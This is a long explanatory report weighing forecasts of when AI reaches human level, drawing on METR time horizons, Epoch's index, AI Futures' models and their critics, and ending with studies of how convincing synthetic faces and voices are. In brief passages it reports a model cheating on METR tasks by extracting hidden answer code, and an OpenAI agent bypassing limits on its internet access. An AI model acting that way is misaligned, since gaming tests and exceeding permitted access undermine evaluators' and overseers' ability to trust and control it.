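| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
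| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures down to Opus 4.6 are rounded and come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). His figure for GPT-5 is higher than METR's original one because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks.

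The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that it may have doubled every four months in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March. Over a year, the horizon would grow about threefold at the seven-month rate, eightfold at the four-month rate, and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

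METR sees no sign that growth is slowing, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Even if there is a limit, the data couldn't show where it lies until growth had begun to slow.

The newest figures are also the least certain. Timothy B. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR had also measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 long tasks when it enlarged the task set. Since adding Mythos, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with those tasks.

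Cheating also makes a model's horizon difficult to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon METR calculates depends heavily on how it counts the runs in which a model cheated.

METR published a new assessment on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models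 are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

A full-time month is about 167 hours of work. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, which is about 14 months at four months per doubling, or 24 months at seven. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 or in the spring of 2028.

The same arithmetic gives later dates for a higher success rate or a longer task:

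| Task | Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working month | 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 80% | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

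Even the slowest of these projections ends in late 2031, which explains why people who trust the trend expect so much so soon. It rests on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate.
- The starting figure is right. If the true 50% horizon in May was five hours, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, each 50% projection would be 7 to 12 months later.
- A month-long task is only a longer version of a day-long one, and doesn't call for some further ability, such as learning from mistakes over several weeks.
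- The work resembles METR's tasks, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark.

An AI that met all these conditions would still not count as AGI under most definitions, because it would have shown its ability only on software and similar work.

### A broader index and the growth of inputs

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but it scores 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

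An ECI point doesn't obviously translate into an amount of work, so forecasters convert points into time horizons. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among models with both measurements, the 80% horizon doubles about every five points. By that rule, Astra's four-point lead over Sol implies a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Naam also describes a chart in which Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

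If Todd's estimate is for 50% success, it fits the trend. Starting from 16 hours in May, the horizon would have reached about 29 hours by November at the slower doubling rate and 45 hours at the faster one. But this only weakly confirms the trend, because the conversion from points to hours itself comes from METR's results on shorter tasks.

The claim that inputs grow steadily is harder to support than the claim that abilities do. AI companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and chips. But METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found its models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

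OpenAI's records also show one input stalling while ability rose. In November 2026 the company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text during the first and largest stage of training, known as pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those three years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Over the same period the time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose from four minutes to about six hours. (OpenAI used little text for the measurement, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact.)

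This partly supports the near-term case, because progress continued when its main source ran out. But it also means that a steady trend can hide a change in its cause, and the next source of progress may not arrive on time. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), expected growth in training compute to slow.

### How AI Futures reached 2027

The AI Futures Project uses a quantitative model to turn such trends into dates. Its main milestone has been the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model estimates how much effective compute reaching it requires. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

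The group at first used METR's time horizon to set that requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, and the answer can change the forecast greatly.

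A revision from April shows how much these forecasts depend on judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because of new data. But he also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new rate.

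By August the group preferred another measure, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift and estimate how quickly the result doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling would make them twice as fast, and the next two would make them three and then five times as fast. The group extends this trend to the uplift it expects from an Automated Coder. It also has a method that uses AI companies' revenue.

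AI Futures moved its dates again after METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than employing the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

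The new date depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Its figure of 80% for the share due to AI was a guess. AI Futures calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of its own *AI 2027* scenario. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions as a whole was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. They published the November update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

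In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI Futures has moved its forecast in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their dates months sooner, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace of development.

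### Forecasts from inside the companies

Developers' forecasts are as early as those of AI Futures, and several concern broader abilities than research. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which leaves about a year. People Matters reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, expects "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027. Lin means systems that match or outperform the best human experts across technical, creative and professional fields. He says the date is his own forecast, not Anthropic's. Such a system would be beyond AGI, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, but not necessarily a superintelligence.

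OpenAI has a narrower target, which is to build an AI model by March 2028 that can advance research on deep learning and alignment. A company may set such a goal without thinking success is more likely than not.

All these people know about unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also benefit from being believed. Anthropic recently went public, and its shares are worth more if investors think its product will soon do most skilled work. But a wish to sell AI doesn't easily explain everything they say. Amodei has publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. Lin wants research to proceed at about a quarter of its present speed and puts the risk that AI eventually causes human extinction at about 20%. So some of these people seem to believe their own dates, although colleagues who work on the same thing every day can easily make the same mistake.

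### Do tidy tests overstate ability at real work?

The main objection to all these forecasts is that benchmarks measure tidier work than people do in their jobs. METR largely concedes this. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out other differences that METR itself lists. None of METR's tasks involves working or competing with other agents, and few penalise a mistake severely or require careful use of a limited resource.

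Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. Naam analysed figures from Google and OpenAI on tasks AI performed for their staff. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths inferred from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

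Part of this gap exists because the people whose times METR uses start a task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer, while a company's own staff already know the code. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If the difference is tenfold, only a three- or fourfold gap is left to explain by messiness or other factors.

Forecasters who trust the trend can also reply that a fixed gap only delays the result. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. This reply holds only if ability at messy tasks grows as fast as ability at tidy ones. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although the horizons were very different and much of the data was less reliable. Naam's strongest evidence against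 equal growth is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap widened. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff may have given the AI harder work as it improved, which would hide some of the progress.

Tests by independent groups also show that models with high scores can't yet do the work of a dependable employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

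METR has responded to the problem by testing a wider range of abilities. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including one about judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is relevant to AI Futures' date because deciding what to test is part of a researcher's job. For AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, models would have to go from producing no useful designs to producing better ones than those researchers could, in little more than a year.

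## The case that it will take decades or new methods

Some people who doubt that AI will overtake humans within a few years think present methods could succeed, but they expect progress to become slower or more expensive, or expect skill at tests to turn into skill at jobs only gradually. Others think present methods lack something necessary, so no amount of spending on them will be enough.

Evidence against one position may not count against the other. If AI kept improving at its present rate and also became cheaper, the first group would be wrong, but the second could reply that the improvement was confined to tasks that suit language models. Needing a new method also doesn't imply a long wait, because someone might find it next year. In the Cybernews poll, at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that AGI already existed or would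 exist within five years.

### The rising cost of each gain

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, accepts METR's measurements but doubts that the gains will stay affordable. METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it gives the model more computing power until adding more stops helping. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord uses one of METR's charts to calculate an hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task divided by the time the task would take a person.

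By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The price of one attempt rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A human software engineer also costs about $120 an hour, but doesn't fail half the time. Ord concludes that part of METR's trend comes from spending that customers could not sustain, so AI in ordinary use will fall increasingly behind the trend. He calls his evidence moderate. It covers few models, and he suspects METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

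*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show how scores on a competition mathematics exam rose with computing power. Using 100 times as much while the model answered raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that, at that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

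Developers could make such increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025 Ord thought developers were probably close to that point. He also estimated, very roughly, that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from xAI's Grok 4, trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

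Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a *fixed* level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini produced 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach about the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and adds that better training algorithms can greatly increase the gains. It concedes that the fall in cost may slow, and that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

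If Epoch AI is right, high cost delays an ability by a few years. An ability that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, and in about three if they fell fivefold a year. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled. *Is AI progress slowing down?* had already called it premature to declare that scaling was over, and OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pretraining has since begun to produce gains again.

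In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", but adds that a benchmark that ignores cost may not show it. To refute him, the time horizon would therefore have to keep doubling through 2027 and 2028 while the hourly cost stayed flat or fell.

Ord's own forecast is earlier than the argument might suggest. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo, whom most people associate with very early dates, also had a wide interval when Ord wrote in March. His median was 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with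 a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. The two men disagree about the odds, but each considers the other's date quite possible.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Even a company willing to pay any price may be unable to buy enough computing power. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that early growth in AI's computing power came partly from diverting existing chip production to AI. If AI's share of advanced chips rose from 5% to 50%, it would have ten times as many without any new factories. Another tenfold increase would require the world to make five times as many chips, even if AI took all of them.

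Factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers, so a memory shortage can hold back data centres even if they have enough processors.

This argument assumes that AI needs ever more computing power to improve. The best objection is that progress may depend less on computing power than it used to. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so a shortage could still slow the search for better methods. The argument would fail if developers' computing power kept growing at its past rate to the end of the decade, or if that growth slowed and AI still improved just as fast.

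### From passing tests to doing jobs

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but numerous, including AI agents' inability to learn on the job and their clumsiness with ordinary computer programs. Self-driving had taught him that reliability comes long after an impressive demonstration, because each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last.

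A simple model helps to estimate the timeline. *Agent economics* describes Ord's finding that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a task, as though the agent ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake at every step. In the paper's example, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

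On this model, raising AI's success rate on a task from 90% to 99% requires a time horizon about ten times as long. That takes 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 months if it doubles every seven. If AI completed a task half the time in May 2026, its success rate on that task would reach 99.9% between mid-2029 and late 2031. So Karpathy can be right that each additional nine of reliability is hard work and still be too pessimistic about how long they will take in total.

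But the decay model is only approximate, and it fits METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview badly. From a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of about five hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours. The choice of model matters far more for longer tasks. With the same 16-hour horizon, the decay model gives less than a 0.1% chance of completing a month of work, while METR's curve gives about 12%. METR has had too few long tasks to show which estimate is closer.

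Karpathy's estimate of a decade would prove too long if, before 2030, a company could leave an AI agent unsupervised in an ordinary desk job and it made errors about as often as a good employee.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They attribute most of the delay to the last two steps. A model can pass a bar exam without showing that it can do most of what lawyers do all day, and a law firm has to learn where the model fails before relying on it. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and work around electric motors.

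In the Wiblin interview, Ord adds that even a superintelligence might start slowly, just as an exceptionally bright graduate would still apply for entry-level jobs. Running a large company takes knowledge of its culture, other people's trust, and experience of events that may come once a decade. He guesses that AI could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. Pooling the experience of many copies would help, but they still couldn't experience a recession before one happened. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn such work, since an AI might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

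So far the evidence is mixed. AI has had no large effect on employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but its revenue and its use at work have both grown faster than most forecasters predicted. The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for anyone else. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to this.

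HLMI is defined by feasibility alone, so slow adoption cannot delay it, but slow adoption can delay the moment when most people notice a difference. If AI took over large parts of many occupations within a year or two of passing realistic tests of that work, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace of adoption.

### Deliberate pauses

Progress may also slow because people decide to slow it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it said it was pausing training of its most capable models after one of its agents had bypassed limits on its internet access. GPT-6.2 nevertheless existed by November, so these pauses have probably delayed progress by weeks or months.

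Some fast forecasts leave out longer timelines. AI Futures expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Anyone who simply extends METR's trend also assumes that no one will, without stating it.

It is hard to say how much time a longer halt would add. Ord prefers a moratorium that would last until society saw a compelling case for ending it to a pause that expires automatically. He concedes that companies could accumulate chips during it, gather just below the permitted limit and race ahead once the limit was lifted, which would recover some of the lost time. A long moratorium could also become normal and discourage investment, so its effects could continue after it ended.

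Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to stop AI development together, because by then leaders would be able to see the danger in existing systems. A joint stop would address the usual objection that a company or country that stops alone loses its lead. He also expects mass unemployment, if it comes, to make slowing AI popular with voters. Rapid progress could therefore lead to a slowdown. This argument for later dates would be weak if AI caused serious harm or widespread job losses and governments still let training continue at full speed.

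### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, holds the best-known version of the view that current AI is missing an ingredient. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

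According to LeCun, an intelligent system must predict what an action will cause before taking it, so that it can reject actions that would go wrong. He calls the part that makes these predictions a world model, and he argues that learning to predict text doesn't produce one.

Gamble's *AI for the Real World* includes a calculation meant to show how much text leaves out. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two million bytes a second from both eyes, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model. This shows that vision supplies a great deal of data, but not that text lacks the necessary information. People born blind reason normally without visual data, although they also learn by touch and movement. Many current models also train on images and video.

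LeCun says he spent about ten years failing to get models to learn about the physical world in the obvious way, by training them to predict the next frame of a video. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on its end, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A model trained to predict every pixel has to try to predict the direction too, which is impossible. Video generators avoid this problem by inventing plausible details, as he explains in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

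His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene. In simplified form it works like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers that describes the scene in the abstract.
2. An encoder does the same for what the system sees a moment later.
3. A second network, the predictor, tries to work out the later description from the earlier one. For planning, it also receives the action taken in between.
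4. Training reduces the difference between the predicted description and the real one. Details that nobody could predict, such as the exact direction of the pen, tend to drop out of the descriptions. Developers have to stop the encoder from cheating by giving every scene the same description, which would make prediction trivial.
5. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

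LeCun regards this kind of search as real reasoning. He calls the written steps of a reasoning model a very inefficient substitute.

Most of his evidence concerns physical work. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes his complaint that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training. He also complains that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. These are serious obstacles to HLMI, but they matter much less for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers only desk jobs.

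LeCun also makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he says manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning. This exception is the weakest point in his case. An agent that repairs a large program has to predict the consequences of each change. If language models can learn to do that from text and practice, LeCun needs to explain which other desk jobs are different. Accounting seems close to programming, while managing a hospital ward seems further away.

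Given this exception, more mathematical proofs would not refute him. A language model would refute him if it had no separately trained world model and could still run an unfamiliar factory process or household robot, planning many steps ahead and rarely failing.

LeCun's own approach is still unproven. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March but in early June had no product and only about a dozen staff. Two papers from his research circle appeared in late May. One gave a formal proof about JEPA, and the other found that current world models are still brittle. LeCun says his group's models can already flag physically impossible events in video, but controlling a factory is a much harder task.

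He has a financial interest in his argument, as the leaders of other AI companies do in theirs. According to Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His claim is about the method, so human-level AI could still come early if JEPA worked within a few years.

### Marcus on unreliable generalisation

Gary Marcus thinks AI still needs a reliable way to handle unfamiliar cases. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, do well on cases that resemble their training examples but are unreliable on others. Training on more examples covers more cases, but users keep encountering new ones. An ordinary addition program, by contrast, works on numbers nobody has added before because it applies a rule. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks with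 explicit rules and symbols.

The uneven abilities of current systems are good evidence for his premise. The strongest evidence against it is the open mathematics problems that OpenAI claims to have solved, since a model can't have copied a proof from its training data if nobody had found one.

Marcus could answer that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check each step and the model can train on the results. He has also cited models' use of programming tools as support for his view, because those tools work with symbols. But if a language model with such tools is the combination he wants, developers already have it, and the lack of it is no longer a reason to expect a long wait. A clear refutation of his view would be a model that, without these tools, was about as reliable on unfamiliar kinds of problems as on familiar ones.

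### The critics' earlier predictions

LeCun, Marcus and Ord have all made predictions that can now be checked. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged that all seven of his predictions for 2024 had been "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. LeCun's clearest failure came in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it.

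| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves with it | Failed: chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Marcus, for 2024 | Several models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance and a price war | Largely held, by his own grading |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No AGI by the end of the year, contrary to Musk's forecast | Held under most definitions, though an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that current AI should count |
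| Marcus, July 2025 | A bullish forecast about AI mathematics by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was "pure fantasy" | Failed, if even a fair share of OpenAI's claimed proofs hold up |
| Ord, February 2026 | A bit of a slowdown in 2026, though not necessarily much | Looks wrong for Anthropic, given the acceleration METR found there |

Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus dismissed him only 14 months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

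Marcus's correct predictions were mostly that something would not happen within a year. A prediction that AGI won't arrive within a year will be right every year until AGI arrives, so being right about 2025 is little evidence about 2030. LeCun and Marcus were wrong about particular abilities they thought language models could not reach, and their case for a missing ingredient depends on the same kind of claim.

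## How realistic synthetic faces, voices and avatars are

The other half of the question rests on the premise that computers already produce realistic voices and avatars. Studies of whether people can tell synthetic material from genuine photographs and recordings seem to contradict each other. In one experiment people did worse than chance, and in another they were right almost nine times out of ten. Much of the difference comes from the medium, but some also comes from how researchers choose the fakes and count the answers.

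### Telling ability from bias

Most of these tests contain equal numbers of real and synthetic items and allow two answers, so someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which is called chance performance. Someone who answers "real" every time also scores 50%, getting every real item right and every fake wrong. If people spot only a fifth of AI-generated faces, they may be unable to see any difference, or they may see one and still be reluctant to call a face fake.

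Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities. It starts from two figures: *H*, the share of real items that a person calls real, and *F*, the share of fakes that the same person calls real. Someone who can't tell them apart has the same figure for both, however high or low it is. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the gap:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

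Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means a person cannot tell real from fake. A second measure, the criterion, uses the average of the same two positions to show which answer a person favours.

A viewer who called 69% of real photographs and 31% of fakes real would have a *d*′ of 1 and no bias. A more trusting viewer who called 93% of real photographs and 69% of fakes real would catch less than half as many fakes, yet also have a *d*′ of about 1. Both can tell real photographs from fakes equally well, but the trusting viewer wants more evidence before calling something fake.

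### Faces in photographs

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known early result in 2022. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) reports that 315 people in the 2022 study classified faces from a set of 128 and were right 48.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. White faces were the hardest to classify, probably because the generator had learned mostly from white faces. In 2023 Miller and others described an effect they called AI hyperrealism, in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of actual humans. They attributed this to synthetic faces looking more average and more familiar than real ones, which people take as a sign of a real person.

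The generators in those early studies produced faces of people who don't exist, and users had little control over the result. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead used ChatGPT, which let them match each fake to a real photograph. They gave it a picture of a stranger and asked for a fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with the same background and lighting. Then they adjusted the colour, contrast and blur by hand until the pair looked alike.

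The 110 people who judged these images were right only 43% of the time. They called about 62% of the real photographs real, but they also called about 80% of the fakes real, and their average *d*′ was −0.50. People who saw no difference would have had a *d*′ near zero, so these participants were responding to something in the fakes that they mistook for a sign of authenticity.

In the second experiment, 115 people judged images of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. They were right 52% of the time, which again was no better than chance, even though celebrities' faces are widely known. Knowing a celebrity's face well mainly made people more likely to answer "real". It raised the estimated share of real photographs they accepted from 59% to 79%, while the share of fakes they caught fell slightly, from 34% to 29%.

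Seeing genuine pictures of the same person alongside the doubtful one did help. When Kramer and colleagues placed two photographs labelled as real on either side of it, another 127 people caught 56% of the fakes, up from 32%. Online, nobody labels the other pictures. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled images and had to say which one was synthetic, if any. They were right 41% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, but they found the fake in only a third of the sets that contained one.

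Two studies from 2026 found that people can do better than this. Sulimani and colleagues tested 54 people, who correctly classified about 65% of both the real and the synthetic faces and showed no bias towards either answer. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on 20 real faces and 20 made with Adobe Firefly, an image generator. Participants saw each face for less than three seconds and still performed significantly above chance.

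Differences between the tests could explain the higher scores, so we can't conclude that fakes have become easier to spot. Ivory's participants first studied labelled examples of each kind and practised with feedback, while those in the ChatGPT experiments did neither. Sulimani's group took its real faces from a research database and its synthetic ones from a commercial website. Participants rated the synthetic faces as much more attractive (4.58 on a seven-point scale, against 3.55 for the real ones), so they could have sorted the faces partly by attractiveness, even if the synthetic images had no visible flaws. About two-thirds of participants said they had relied on skin texture.

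Some people are also better than others at detecting AI-generated faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) compared 283 super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces, with 381 ordinary viewers, and the super-recognisers did better.

Even where people did best, they were wrong about a third of the time, even though they knew that some of the faces were fake. Someone scrolling past a profile picture has no such warning, and Ivory's group cites a theory that people assume things are authentic until something makes them suspicious. So for a single portrait, AI has achieved realism for most practical purposes.

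### Voices reading a sentence

Queen Mary University of London announced in 2025 that AI voices had caught up with human ones. In the paper behind the announcement, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 40 real speakers from about four minutes of recordings each. They also generated 40 voices with no human original. Every voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows.

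In October 2024, 50 listeners heard the 40 clones and recordings of the 40 speakers. They called 58% of the clones and 62% of the recordings human. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which was not reliably different from zero. Another 50 listeners heard the voices with no human original and could tell them from real recordings much more easily. They called 41% of those voices and 81% of the recordings human, for a *d*′ of 1.30. A third group heard all three kinds together and called 70% of the clones, 72% of the real recordings and 39% of the voices with no human original human.

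The headline of Queen Mary University of London's press page, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is therefore true of the clones but not of AI voices in general. Nadine Lavan, who co-led the study, says on the page that cloning takes only minimal expertise, a few minutes of recordings and "almost no money".

Convincing fakes also make people doubt genuine speech. Two experiments, each with 50 listeners, used the same recordings of real people. Listeners called 81% of these recordings human when the other voices were plainly synthetic, but only 62% when the others were good clones.

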